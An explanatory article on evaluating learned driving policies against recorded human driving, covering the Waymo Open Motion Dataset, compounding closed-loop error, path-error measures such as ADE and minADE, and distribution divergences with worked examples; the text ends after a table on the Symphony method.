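# Measuring How Closely Learned Driving Policies Match Recorded Human Drivers

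## What does it mean for a driving policy to be faithful to human drivers?

A driving policy is a learned rule that turns what a road user observes, such as the lane ahead and nearby cars, into their next action, usually steering and acceleration. Engineers train these policies to drive autonomous vehicles and to simulate traffic for testing those vehicles. For both purposes, they often judge a policy by how closely it matches human driving recorded on real roads. A policy that matches well is faithful to human drivers, but it may not be safe, lawful or efficient, because people speed, brake late and sometimes crash.

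The comparison matters because so much testing happens in software. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* that tests on public roads are slow and expensive and can endanger other people, while closed tracks lack the unpredictability of real traffic. When the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) announced its latest simulator, it said its driving system had covered billions of miles in virtual worlds. Regulators may eventually use simulated driving tests to decide whether a vehicle is safe to deploy, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Raquel Urtasun, founder of the self-driving company Waabi, told Axios that in the meantime companies should have to prove that their simulators are realistic.

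### The recorded driving

Much of this research takes its human driving data from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. The dataset contains more than 570 hours of driving recorded by Waymo's sensor-equipped cars in six US cities. The team searched a far larger store of recordings for 20-second segments of interactions between road users, such as merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and pedestrians crossing in front of cars, so the dataset is not a random sample of driving.

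Researchers mostly work with shorter windows cut from those segments. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) set up the most used public test of how realistic simulated road users are. It reports 486,995 windows for training, 44,097 for validation and 44,920 for testing. Each window has 1.1 seconds of history and 8 seconds of future, at ten snapshots a second (10 Hz). The windows overlap, and all come from 103,354 segments, so the training set holds less independent evidence than its size suggests.

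The log of a scene records how its road users moved. For every tenth of a second, it represents each one as a box with a position, size, heading and velocity. The log comes with a map and the states of the traffic lights. To produce a rollout, a simulator places the road users where they were at the end of the history and lets the policy drive for the remaining 80 steps. A multi-agent policy drives many road users at once, each from its own point of view.

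Nobody measured steering or pedal use in the surrounding cars, and even the cars' positions are estimates. Labelling by hand would have cost too much, so a perception system estimated the tracks afterwards from the laser scans, using frames from before and after each moment. The tracks are good but noisy, with gaps where something blocked the view. Researchers must therefore infer what a driver did from where the car went. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, inferred acceleration and steering this way, using a simple model of how a vehicle turns. They used only the recording car's own track because the surrounding cars' tracks are noisier.

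The recording car is a Waymo vehicle, and Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, write that the dataset's trajectories mostly reflect autonomous-driving software from before 2021. If so, a "human demonstration" taken from that car is at least partly the driving of older autonomous-driving software. Compared with robotaxis that Zhang and colleagues filmed from a helicopter in Phoenix in 2023, the dataset had too few short headways (gaps to the vehicle in front) and too few abrupt decelerations. Smoothing in the perception system would produce that pattern, though they grant that newer software and different streets could explain part of it.

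### Open loop, closed loop and log replay

The simplest way to learn a policy from logs is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. Training adjusts the policy π to give a high probability to the recorded action *a* in each recorded situation *o*, typically by minimising the average of −log π(*a* | *o*).

In an open-loop test, the cloned policy receives the recorded situation at every step, regardless of its previous action, and the tester compares its action with the recorded driver's. In a closed-loop test, the policy's action moves the vehicle, and the next observation comes from the vehicle's new position.

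Log replay lies between the two. The simulator runs the tested vehicle in closed loop but moves everyone else along their recorded paths. This takes little compute, and the other cars' movements are real, but they only make sense while the tested vehicle stays near the position of the car it replaced. If it brakes a second earlier than the human did, the car behind may hit it because that car cannot react. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports at-fault collisions separately from collisions of any kind. Waymo (2026) compares log replay to stepping into a video replay and considers it insufficient for testing its cars.

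Montali and colleagues observe that replayed traffic makes other drivers look far more aggressive than they are, because replayed vehicles never give way. Vehicles that follow the car in front using hand-written rules tend to give way too readily. Recorded human drives can also score badly when the surroundings change. For *LaWanle*, a benchmark of turns, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded human drives in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator that adds scripted vehicles to most of its scenarios. The human drives scored 0.88 in scenarios without added vehicles and 0.15 in scenarios with them. The low score doesn't show that the people drove badly, since the added vehicles weren't there when they drove.

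### Why small errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy picks a different action from the human with probability ε, measured in situations that humans reached. If the situations stayed like that, it would make about *T*ε mistakes over *T* steps. In closed loop, though, one mistake can put the car somewhere no recorded driver ever was. There ε promises nothing, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too. A mistake at step *t* can then cost all the *T* − *t* steps that remain, and adding this up over every *t* gives a total that grows with the square of *T*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result as

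J(policy) ≤ J(human) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a drive and each step costs between 0 and 1. For an 80-step scene and an error rate of 1%, *T*ε is 0.8 and *T*²ε is 64.

This is a worst case, but some problems reach it. The penalty shrinks to *uT*ε if ε is the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches. Here *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the penalty if a human takes over immediately afterwards, and it is small where a driver can recover within a few steps. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous controls, such as a steering angle, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the drive, even when the physical system is stable.

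Driving models show this effect. Montali and colleagues turned Wayformer, a motion-forecasting model, into a policy by having it repeatedly plan, drive a little and plan again. When it replanned every half second, it ended up 2.5 m from the recorded positions on average. When it replanned every tenth of a second, it was 6.8 m away, not much better than assuming that everyone holds their speed and heading (7.9 m). The more frequent planning, which ought to help a driver, mostly meant that the model had to work from its own output five times as often.

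Turns at junctions give the clearest evidence. Gao and colleagues found that when four leading camera-based models planned from logged human positions, their plans succeeded on 86–95% of turns under a strict rule. When those four and two others drove by themselves, they passed 36% on average, even under a looser rule. Other causes, such as flaws in the simulated camera images, could produce a gap like that. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked that possibility in a simulator of the same kind. Open-loop errors were nearly the same on reconstructed images as on real ones, while one model's error grew quickly with the time horizon once it drove itself. Gao and colleagues also rotated each plan to cancel the car's current heading error, which was typically less than 2°. With this correction, 36 of 71 failed turns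 finished cleanly, while rotating by the same angle in a random direction rescued three.

Closed-loop failures can also have causes other than compounding error. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained a clone to 97–99% open-loop accuracy, but in closed loop it brought only about half of the vehicles to their goals and crashed 12–14% of them. Much of the shortfall seems to come from rounding actions to the 651 that the policy could choose from, and from putting the clone in charge of vehicles unlike the one it had copied. When the clone drove the recording car, whose track it had learned from, it reached the goal 73% of the time. That car reached the goal only 78% of the time even when its own inferred actions were replayed with the same rounding.

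### Learning without copying

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch between training and driving because the policy learns from situations that its own actions lead to. The policy learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward and adjusting to collect more of it over the whole drive. In self-play, copies of the policy control all the road users in the scene and learn together, so the surrounding traffic improves along with the driver. This requires no human data.

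Self-play gives a policy no particular reason to drive as people do. Cornelisse and colleagues use a reward of +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A policy could earn the full reward while driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, as long as its copies had learned the same habit. The policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), trained without human data on a map of Tartu, Estonia, got through intersections without collisions in purpose-built scenarios. But they disregarded stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, which is riskier among strangers than among copies of the same policy. Designers can write more human habits into the reward, or penalise the policy for straying from a reference policy, which is a fixed imitation of human drivers. With the penalty, distance from human driving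 is used in training as well as in testing.

### Traffic or driver

How much fidelity a policy needs, and of what kind, depends on its use. A policy that simulates traffic must represent the whole population of drivers, including hesitant, pushy and distracted ones. Several entrants to the Waymo benchmark filtered collisions out of their simulations, and Montali and colleagues warn that this can remove the rare, bad driving that occurs on real roads. An autonomous vehicle tested among unusually careful drivers will look safer than it is. Simulated traffic must also react believably when the tested vehicle does something the recorded one never did. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) call this the core requirement for closed-loop simulation and say that cloned road users may fail to meet it even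 when they match the logs.

The policy that controls the vehicle is a single driver, and it should not drive like a distracted person. It does need to fit in with other traffic so that people can predict what it will do. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reported that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco* recounts that a Waymo manager had expected a trade-off but says there was none, because an assertive car is more predictable and blends in, though this is one company's impression of its own product. A San Francisco resident told the Journal that she did not want to sit behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street, but she did not entirely trust the cars to judge the risk either.

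### One recorded future

Both jobs are difficult because the log records only what one driver did in a situation where others might have acted differently. For example, when a light turns yellow as a car approaches a junction, some drivers would stop and others would go.

Suppose 60% of drivers would go through a junction and 40% would stop. A policy that reproduced those proportions exactly would agree with the log in 52% of such scenes (0.6² + 0.4²). A policy that always went would agree in 60%, so it would score higher on simple agreement despite matching the population less closely. Worse, a policy trained to minimise its average squared distance from the recorded paths would average the two outcomes and stop in the middle of the junction.

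Montali and colleagues define realistic road users as those that match the distribution of what happens in real driving, but acknowledge that nobody can write that distribution down. We have only samples from it, and only one for any given scene, because the same people never meet again in the same positions at the same speeds. The log also doesn't show how they would have responded if one of them had acted differently.

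A log records only one of the actions a human might have taken in each situation, and researchers deal with the missing alternatives at three levels. They can compare paths by measuring how many metres the policy strays from the recorded one, but this counts a different route as an error even if it was just as human. They can compare distributions by running many rollouts and checking whether speeds, gaps and collisions are spread as they are in the logs. This tolerates a different choice at a yellow light but can miss differences in who did what, and when. They can also compare decisions by checking the probability the policy gives each possible action in a situation against the probability that a human would take it. The log doesn't contain the human probabilities, so a reference policy has to supply them, and its errors in imitating people affect the measurement.

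## How far does the policy stray from the recorded path?

The most direct way to compare a policy with a human driver is to measure the distance between their paths. Displacement error is the distance in metres between the simulated and recorded positions at the same moment. If ŷₜ is the simulated position at step *t*, yₜ the recorded one and *T* the number of steps, then

average displacement error (ADE) = (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

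final displacement error (FDE) = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖

Rahmani and colleagues list both as open-loop measures, but researchers also apply the same formulas to closed-loop rollouts. Some instead use the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which squares the distances before averaging, so large misses count for more.

Timing affects these numbers as much as the route does. Suppose a policy follows the recorded route exactly, at the same steady 15 m/s (54 km/h), but half a second behind the human. It is 7.5 m behind at every step, so its ADE is 7.5 m. A car level with the human but in the next lane would be only about 3.5 m away. Some researchers therefore split the error into sideways and lengthwise parts.

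### When matching people raises the error

Suppose drivers at a junction go left, straight or right equally often, and the three routes end in a row with neighbouring endpoints 10 m apart. The left and right endpoints are 20 m apart.

One policy matches human drivers exactly, choosing each of the three routes a third of the time. Its expected final error is (0 + 10 + 10)/3 = 6.7 m when the human went straight and (0 + 10 + 20)/3 = 10 m when the human turned, which averages 8.9 m over all drivers. Another policy always goes straight, so its error is zero for a third of drivers and 10 m for the rest. Its average error is 6.7 m, a quarter lower than the first policy's, even though it never turns.

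The same thing happens with other layouts. A policy's expected error in a scene is a weighted average of the expected errors of the paths it might take, so no mixture of paths can have a lower expected error than always taking the best one. Selecting policies by ADE or FDE therefore pushes them towards a single predictable choice.

The same starting situation can lead to several outcomes at real junctions too. *SMART-R1*, the traffic model in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), produced three from the same start at an intersection where one car was turning left and another was going straight. In one rollout both cars held back, in another the left-turning car gave way, and in the third the car going straight did. All three are believable, but at most one can match the recording, so path error would penalise at least two.

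### The best of several rollouts

The usual remedy is to run the policy *K* times from the same start and score only the rollout closest to the log. This gives the minimum average displacement error (minADE) and, for the endpoint alone, the minimum final displacement error (minFDE). The policy can take other routes without penalty, as long as one of its rollouts resembles what the human did.

The table adds a third policy to the junction example, one that goes straight 80% of the time, left 10% and right 10%.

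| Policy | Expected FDE | minFDE, 6 rollouts | minFDE, 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches human frequencies | 8.9 m | 0.9 m | 0.0 m |
| 80% straight, 10% each way | 7.3 m | 3.5 m | 0.2 m |
| Always straight | 6.7 m | 6.7 m | 6.7 m |

With 32 rollouts, the number used in the Waymo benchmark, minFDE detects the policy that never turns. But it is barely affected by the wrong frequencies of the 80% policy, because the chance of 32 rollouts without a left turn is only 0.9³², or 3.4%. An autonomous car tested among drivers following that policy would meet turning vehicles less than a third as often as on the real road. minFDE also counts only the closest rollout, so the other 31 could all end in crashes without changing the result. Results also depend heavily on the number of rollouts, so a minADE from six rollouts can't be compared with one from 32.

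### Joint futures

In a scene with several road users, the minimum can be taken in two ways. Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, show that the difference is just the order of two operations:

per road user: (1/*N*) Σₙ minₖ ADE(*n*, *k*)

per scene: minₖ (1/*N*) Σₙ ADE(*n*, *k*)

Here *N* is the number of road users and ADE(*n*, *k*) is the error of road user *n* in rollout *k*. The per-road-user version can take each road user's best path from a different rollout, while the scene-level version, often written minSADE, must take all the paths from the same rollout.

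Suppose car A went first in the log while car B waited. A policy produces two rollouts, one in which both cars go and collide and one in which both wait. Scoring each car by its own best rollout takes A from the first and B from the second, which gives an error of zero even though neither rollout matches the log. If going and waiting end 10 m apart, the scene-level final error is 5 m, because each rollout gets one of the two cars wrong. The scene-level error is never smaller than the per-car error. For models that predict pedestrians' paths, Weng and colleagues found that it was often twice as large with 20 samples.

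A policy can have a low scene-level error and still drive badly. *TrafficSim* (Suo, Regalado and colleagues, 2021) ran 15 rollouts per scene and reported collisions as well as path error. One imitation policy, trained to fool a classifier that tried to tell its driving from human driving, had a minSADE of 1.19 m, but about 10% of its vehicles collided. A hand-written car-following model had a much larger error, 3.03 m, but only 1.2% of its vehicles collided. The paper's own policy did better than either on both measures (0.57 m and 0.5%), so a policy can stay close to the recorded paths and also avoid collisions, but neither measure could have replaced the other.

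### Conflicting rankings in the Waymo benchmark

The 2023 results of the Waymo benchmark show how much the choice of measure matters. MTR+++ had the lowest ADE of any entry, 2.125 m, and a realism score of 0.608 (this score compares distributions of behaviour, and higher is better). MVTE had the best realism score, 0.645, but its ADE was 3.859 m, 82% higher than that of MTR+++. Their minADEs were almost equal, at 1.679 m for MTR+++ and 1.674 m for MVTE.

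MVTE draws on a pool of model variants to make its rollouts more diverse, which, as the junction example suggests, would raise its average distance from the log without hurting its best rollout. Montali and colleagues found that entries with lower minADE tended to have higher realism scores, while ADE showed no such trend. The tendency is loose, though, since a Wayformer policy that repeated one rollout 32 times had a realism score of 0.575 with a minADE of 2.498 m, ahead of JointMultiPath++, which scored 0.533 with 2.049 m. The disagreement also does not prove that MVTE drives more like people, because the realism score has its own weaknesses. Researchers still report both kinds of number, as in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026).

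### Giving the policy the human's destination

The tester can remove much of the junction problem by giving the policy the end of the recorded path as its destination, then measuring how far it strays on the way. This goal-conditioned measure of error seems fair, since the human driver knew the destination too.

Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022) measured policies this way over eight seconds in 200 scenes in *Nocturne*, an early simulator built on the Waymo dataset. A self-play policy, trained without copying any human actions, stayed closer to the human paths than a behavioural clone trained to copy them. The self-play policy had an ADE of 3.1 m and an FDE of 6.1 m, compared with 5.6 m and 9.2 m for the clone. It also reached 72% of its goals, compared with 25% for the clone, and 20% of its vehicles collided, compared with 38%.

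Vinitsky and colleagues caution that self-play's low error may simply mean that most of the scenes have one best path, which any competent driver would take, so it doesn't show that self-play is especially human. Only about a quarter of the vehicles had a recorded path that crossed another vehicle's, so both policies' errors were averaged over many vehicles that had nobody to negotiate with. The simulator also removed the pedestrians and cyclists that the human drivers may have been reacting to.

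The destination can also reveal too much. In an eight-second log, it is wherever the car was when the recording ended. If that was at a stop line, it reveals that the driver stopped, which may be the decision under test. Some goals in *Nocturne* required a car to stop in the middle of a highway, often because of a queue that the recording car couldn't see. Cornelisse and Vinitsky later used goal-conditioned error to evaluate human-regularized PPO, their self-play method that penalizes straying from a reference policy.

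### Testing for known human habits

Researchers have long put other measures beside path error. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, used recordings of US Highway 101 in California from NGSIM, a public traffic dataset. They replaced 100 recorded vehicles with copies of a learned policy, ran the traffic for 20 seconds and evaluated it at three levels:

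- path error, together with errors in speed and position within the lane
- undesirable events: collisions, driving off the road and hard braking
- emergent properties: lane changes per vehicle, time gaps to the vehicle in front and the spread of speeds

Adding penalties for the undesirable events to an imitation method improved the results at all three levels. Collisions fell, as expected, since the training penalised them directly. Lane changes and time gaps also became more human, which is better evidence of improvement because no penalty applied to them. This kind of evaluation also suits long rollouts because, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out, two nearly identical starts can lead to very different traffic within seconds.

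A more pointed test is to check whether a model's output shows a habit that traffic psychologists have already documented. *Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) did this with three models that predicted vehicles' paths on two NGSIM highways. The habit was that, where a slip road joins the highway, the vehicle with a clear lead in arrival time merges first. All three models reproduced it almost perfectly (R² above 0.99), even though their errors five seconds ahead were 4.5, 5.6 and 6.2 m. One of the models ignored surrounding traffic, so reproducing this habit is weak evidence that a model captures interaction between vehicles.

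None of the three models reproduced the courtesy lane change, in which a highway driver moves over to let someone in. Human drivers on Highway 101 changed lanes significantly more often when they and the merging vehicle were due at the merging point within a second of each other. The evidence for this habit is thin, though, because it appeared in only one of ten combinations of highway and time window, with a *p*-value of 0.037. Ten independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 40% of the time by chance. The study also looked only at each model's most likely path. If one driver in ten changes lanes in some situation, even a perfect model's most likely path would stay in lane. The comparison between models is more informative, because the model with the lowest path error predicted the fewest lane changes. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that asking what average error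 is low enough is "fundamentally ill-posed".

Later studies concentrate on which car goes first. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues, 2025) shows two predictions with similar final errors, only one of which has the right car yielding. To detect the order automatically, the researchers track which way the line between the two cars rotates as the cars pass. They count predictions only up to the last moment when either car could still have gone first. On 41 encounters from the nuScenes driving dataset, with predictions six seconds ahead, the learned model AgentFormer got the order right 74.0% of the time, compared with 80.6% for simply assuming that both cars would hold their speed and heading. With so few encounters the gap may not mean much, but the learned model shows no sign of an advantage.

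A constant-velocity baseline can also have lower path error than learned predictors, even in situations that call for a reaction. In *SIREN-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of encounters with emergency vehicles, the baseline had an average displacement error (ADE) of 1.44 m, against 1.88 m for the best learned predictor, even though it doesn't respond to sirens. The learned predictors had been trained on other datasets, which probably explains some of the gap.

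Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) report a similar case for pedestrian crossings in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*. They used reinforcement learning to train simulated pedestrians and drivers with human limits on vision and movement. The version with only the vision limits had an ADE of 4.60 m, but its cars never yielded because the pedestrians always hurried across first. The version with only the movement limits had a higher ADE of 5.61 m, but its cars did yield, though too abruptly. Its final error was lower (9.41 m against 11.36 m), so the two measures give different rankings. With both limits, the ADE fell to 2.87 m and cars yielded, but pedestrians still usually crossed first in cases where the real car had gone first.

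Gap acceptance, the decision to cross or merge in front of an approaching vehicle, is easier to test because psychologists have measured it for decades. The framework in *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (2023) can compare models that predict only this decision with models that predict whole paths. It trains one path predictor on accepted gaps and another on rejected gaps, then mixes their outputs according to the predicted probability of acceptance. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) varies the gaps in simulation and checks whether pedestrians accept more of them when the car would take longer to reach them. It also checks whether pedestrians start crossing earlier when a yielding car approaches slowly or stops further back. The model has to match measured human values where they exist, and otherwise only has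 to show the right trend, which is much easier.

### Where path error still helps

Path error works best when a driver has few reasonable alternatives, as on a single-lane road with a known destination and little traffic. It also works over short periods, before different choices can separate the paths.

Distance from the recorded path is also useful for finding faults in a single policy. Wayformer's error jumped when it replanned more often. Since only that setting had changed, different but equally human choices are unlikely to explain the jump.

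A large minADE over many rollouts means that none of them came close to the path the human drove, while a small minADE shows only that at least one did.

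## Which divergences compare the spread of human and simulated behaviour?

Comparing distributions avoids penalising a policy for a choice that another human would have made. Researchers measure a quantity such as speed for many human and simulated drivers, then use a divergence to summarise the difference between the two distributions as a single number. That number depends on which divergence they choose and how they build the distributions.

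### Formulas and a worked example

Suppose drivers on a road fall into three speed bins, each 10 m/s wide. Among humans, 70% are slow, 25% medium and 5% fast. A policy produces 75% slow drivers, 25% medium and none fast, as if every fast driver had moved to the slow bin. The human distribution is P = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and the policy's is Q = (0.75, 0.25, 0), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares in bin *i*.

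The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from human to policy is

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

For each human driver, the KL divergence takes the log of how many times more common their speed is among humans than in the simulation, then averages over all the humans. In the example it is infinite, because 5% of humans drive at a speed that has zero probability under the policy. It would still be infinite if only one human in a million drove that fast.

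In the other direction, from policy to human, KL(Q‖P) is 0.75 ln(0.75/0.70), or 0.052 nats (the unit of information used with natural logarithms). It averages over the policy's drivers, none of whom is fast, so the empty bin adds nothing, and the missing fast drivers affect the result only through the small surplus of slow ones. KL(Q‖P) becomes infinite in the opposite case, when a policy does something that no human does.

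The direction also matters in training. Behavioural cloning minimises the human-to-policy divergence (apart from a constant), which pushes the policy to give some probability to everything people do. Training that minimises the policy-to-human divergence tends to drop rare behaviour. *Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) explains that behaviour the policy hardly ever produces contributes little to the training loss, even if people do it.

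The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to pick a human or a simulated driver. The divergence is the average amount of information that the driver's speed gives about the result of the toss. Here it is 0.018 nats, because a fast driver must be human but other speeds give almost no information. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance (0.133 here), and some use base-2 logarithms (0.026 bits), so figures from two papers may not be on the same scale.

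The Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1, compares square roots of probabilities:

H(P, Q) = √(½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

Taking square roots gives rare behaviour more weight. In the example, the distance is 0.16, and the fast bin contributes 98% of the sum under the outer square root.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, which is 0.05 here. It equals the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any event, so the share of drivers in any bin or combination of bins differs by at most five percentage points. The value is this small even though the policy reproduces none of the fast drivers.

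The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of drivers moved times how far they move. In the example, 5% of drivers must move two bins, so the distance is 0.1 bin widths, or 1 m/s. A policy whose drivers all went 1 m/s slower than humans would have the same distance, even though it would still have nearly all the fast drivers.

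Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Chen and colleagues list among the measures of realism, needs no bins. It relies on a kernel *k*, a function that gives a high value to similar drivers and a low value to different ones:

MMD² = E[*k*(x, x′)] + E[*k*(y, y′)] − 2 E[*k*(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are human drivers picked at random, y and y′ are simulated drivers, and E means the average. If the two groups are alike, drivers resemble members of the other group as much as members of their own, and the terms cancel. The result depends on the kernel's width. MMD is 0.066 with a bell-shaped kernel one bin wide, but only 0.010 with one ten bins wide, because all three speeds then count as nearly the same.

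The table adds a second policy, (0.70, 0.30, 0), whose missing fast drivers have become medium rather than slow.

| Measure | Fast drivers become slow | Fast drivers become medium |
|---|---|---|
| KL, human to policy | infinite | infinite |
| KL, policy to human | 0.052 nats | 0.055 nats |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.018 nats | 0.018 nats |
| Hellinger distance | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.05 |
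| Wasserstein distance | 0.10 bin widths | 0.05 bin widths |
| MMD, kernel one bin wide | 0.066 | 0.044 |

Only the Wasserstein distance and MMD take account of how far apart the human and simulated values are. The other measures treat the bins as unordered labels, so swapping "medium" with "slow" in both distributions would not change their results.

Fauth's master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, *Evaluating Traffic and Scenario Generation using Fidelity and Diversity Metrics* (2025), used the Waymo benchmark's feature histograms to measure how far drives simulated by seven methods were from recorded ones. A Wasserstein distance correlated at −0.86 with the benchmark's realism score, while a distance that compared the histograms bin by bin correlated at −0.52. Both distances used the score's bins and weights, which explains some of their agreement with it but not the large gap between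 the two correlations.

### Bins, smoothing and sample size

The choice of bins can matter more than the choice of formula. If the researchers merge the medium and fast bins, the human distribution becomes (0.70, 0.30) and the policy's becomes (0.75, 0.25). The KL divergence from human to policy then drops from infinity to 0.006 nats, though the policy hasn't changed.

Researchers usually avoid the infinity by smoothing, which gives every bin a small minimum probability, because the policy might have produced a fast driver in a longer simulation. The human-to-policy KL is 0.15 nats if that minimum is one in a thousand and 0.49 nats if it is one in a million. The KL divergence between histograms with empty bins therefore depends partly on the minimum chosen.

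Small samples can also make identical populations look different. Even if the simulation copied the human population perfectly, 8% of samples of 50 drivers would contain no fast drivers (0.95⁵⁰), and without smoothing each of those samples would have an infinite KL divergence. Two samples of 100 drivers from the same population have a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.005 nats on average, more than a quarter of the 0.018 in the example. This error grows roughly in proportion to the number of bins. Counting every snapshot as a separate observation hides the problem, because a single rollout yields 80 speeds from one driver.

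Rare events can even reverse the ranking. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) compares how many road users enter and leave a scene. A likelihood-based score wrongly gave the highest marks to scenes that no road user entered, so the paper uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for those counts.

### Pooled or scene by scene

Most studies pool drivers from many scenes into one distribution. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, for example, collects speeds, turning rates and distances to the nearest road user across the whole simulated scene and compares each with real data using Jensen–Shannon distance. Pooling puts many samples in each distribution, but it discards the link between what drivers did and where they were.

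Suppose 90% of drivers turn left at one junction and 10% at another, and the dataset has as many drivers from each. A policy with those two percentages swapped would still turn left half the time overall, as humans do, so any divergence between turning choices pooled across the junctions would be zero. *OccSim* (2026), which simulates traffic over several kilometres, raises the more extreme case of a model that could pass a pooled test by repeating one plausible scene. That scene would need a typical mix of behaviour, which isn't hard to achieve when the test compares only one or two features.

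Comparing speeds separately at each time step keeps part of the context. *REARL* (2026), a simulation framework that combines traffic data with a large language model, computes the Hellinger distance between real and simulated speeds at each decision step in a five-second window, then averages the results. A policy that braked at the wrong moment could not offset that error later in the window. However, each step still mixes speeds from different vehicles.

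Comparing the human and simulated distributions within each scene would require many human drives from the same start, but the log has only one. A histogram of one driver puts all its probability in one bin, so even a perfect policy would have a positive divergence from it wherever people vary. The Waymo benchmark therefore measures how probable the recorded behaviour is under a distribution built from the policy's rollouts.

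### Separate features or joint behaviour

Comparing features one at a time can miss a bad interaction. Suppose half of human drivers follow the car in front at 10 m/s with a gap of 15 m, and the other half at 30 m/s with a gap of 45 m, so all of them are 1.5 seconds behind. If a policy's slow drivers leave 45 m and its fast drivers leave 15 m, its speeds and gaps each match the human distributions, but its fast drivers are only 0.5 seconds behind.

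The speed distributions match exactly, as do the gap distributions, so every divergence in the table would be zero for both features. But half of the policy's drivers are only half a second behind the next car at highway speed, so close that few people could react in time to survive if that car stopped dead. If the researchers compared speed and gap together, they would find no combination common to both groups, and total variation would be 1, its maximum.

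Joint comparison soon needs more data than is available, though. Ten bins per feature make a thousand bins for three features, and most of those would be empty. One way to avoid this is to compare a single feature that already describes the interaction. In the example, that could be the time gap (the distance divided by the follower's speed), for which the Wasserstein distance between policy and humans is two seconds. *REARL* reports the average time gap next to its speed comparison for this reason.

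*A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving* (2026) describes each encounter between two vehicles at an intersection by five numbers. Four are the time to collision and the closing speed, each measured when a driver starts to adjust speed and again when the adjustment ends. The fifth is how long the adjustment takes. All five depend on both vehicles, but the paper compares the real and simulated distributions of each number separately, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. A policy could therefore match the distributions of starting and ending values while combining them in ways that human drivers don't.

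Another option is to compare features learned by a neural network. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) passed 33,398 recorded highway trajectories, and matching simulated ones, through part of a motion-forecasting model that turns the movement of several vehicles into a list of numbers, then compared the two resulting distributions. The energy distance (a close relative of MMD) from real traffic was 0.0186 for its self-play policy and 0.0233 for a hand-written car-following model. The Fréchet distance, which compares the distributions' centres and spreads, was 5.52 for self-play and 6.35 for the car-following model. Both distances suggest that self-play was closer to human traffic. It is harder to tell how close, because the distances have no physical units and don't reflect any driving habit that the forecasting model ignores.

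Rahmani and colleagues recommend checking consistency across the scene as well, for instance by counting collisions between any pair of simulated road users.

### Route choice in *Symphony*

*Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022), from Waymo, is one of the clearest demonstrations that a divergence can detect differences that path error misses. The method aims to stop cloned road users from crashing. It runs several rollouts of a scene in parallel, and a classifier trained to tell simulated driving from recorded driving scores them as they run. Every two seconds, the simulator drops the half that scored as less realistic and copies the rest.

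The researchers worried that this search would remove unusual but human choices. To check, they recorded the curvature of the branch each vehicle took where a lane splits, such as on the approach to a four-way stop. They sorted the curvatures into 201 bins and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's histogram and the log's. In the table, a learned policy drives two vehicles for ten seconds while the others replay their recorded paths. The data come from Waymo's private collection, and minSADE is the lowest scene-level error among 16 rollouts.

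| Policy | Runs with a collision | ADE | minSADE | Curvature divergence (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural clone | 16.7% | 5.80 m | 2.16 m | 2.82 |
| Clone with search | 1.8% | 4.83 m | 2.07 m | 5.28 |
| Clone with search and a route chosen first | 1.8% | 4.30 m | 1.96 m | 1.24 |

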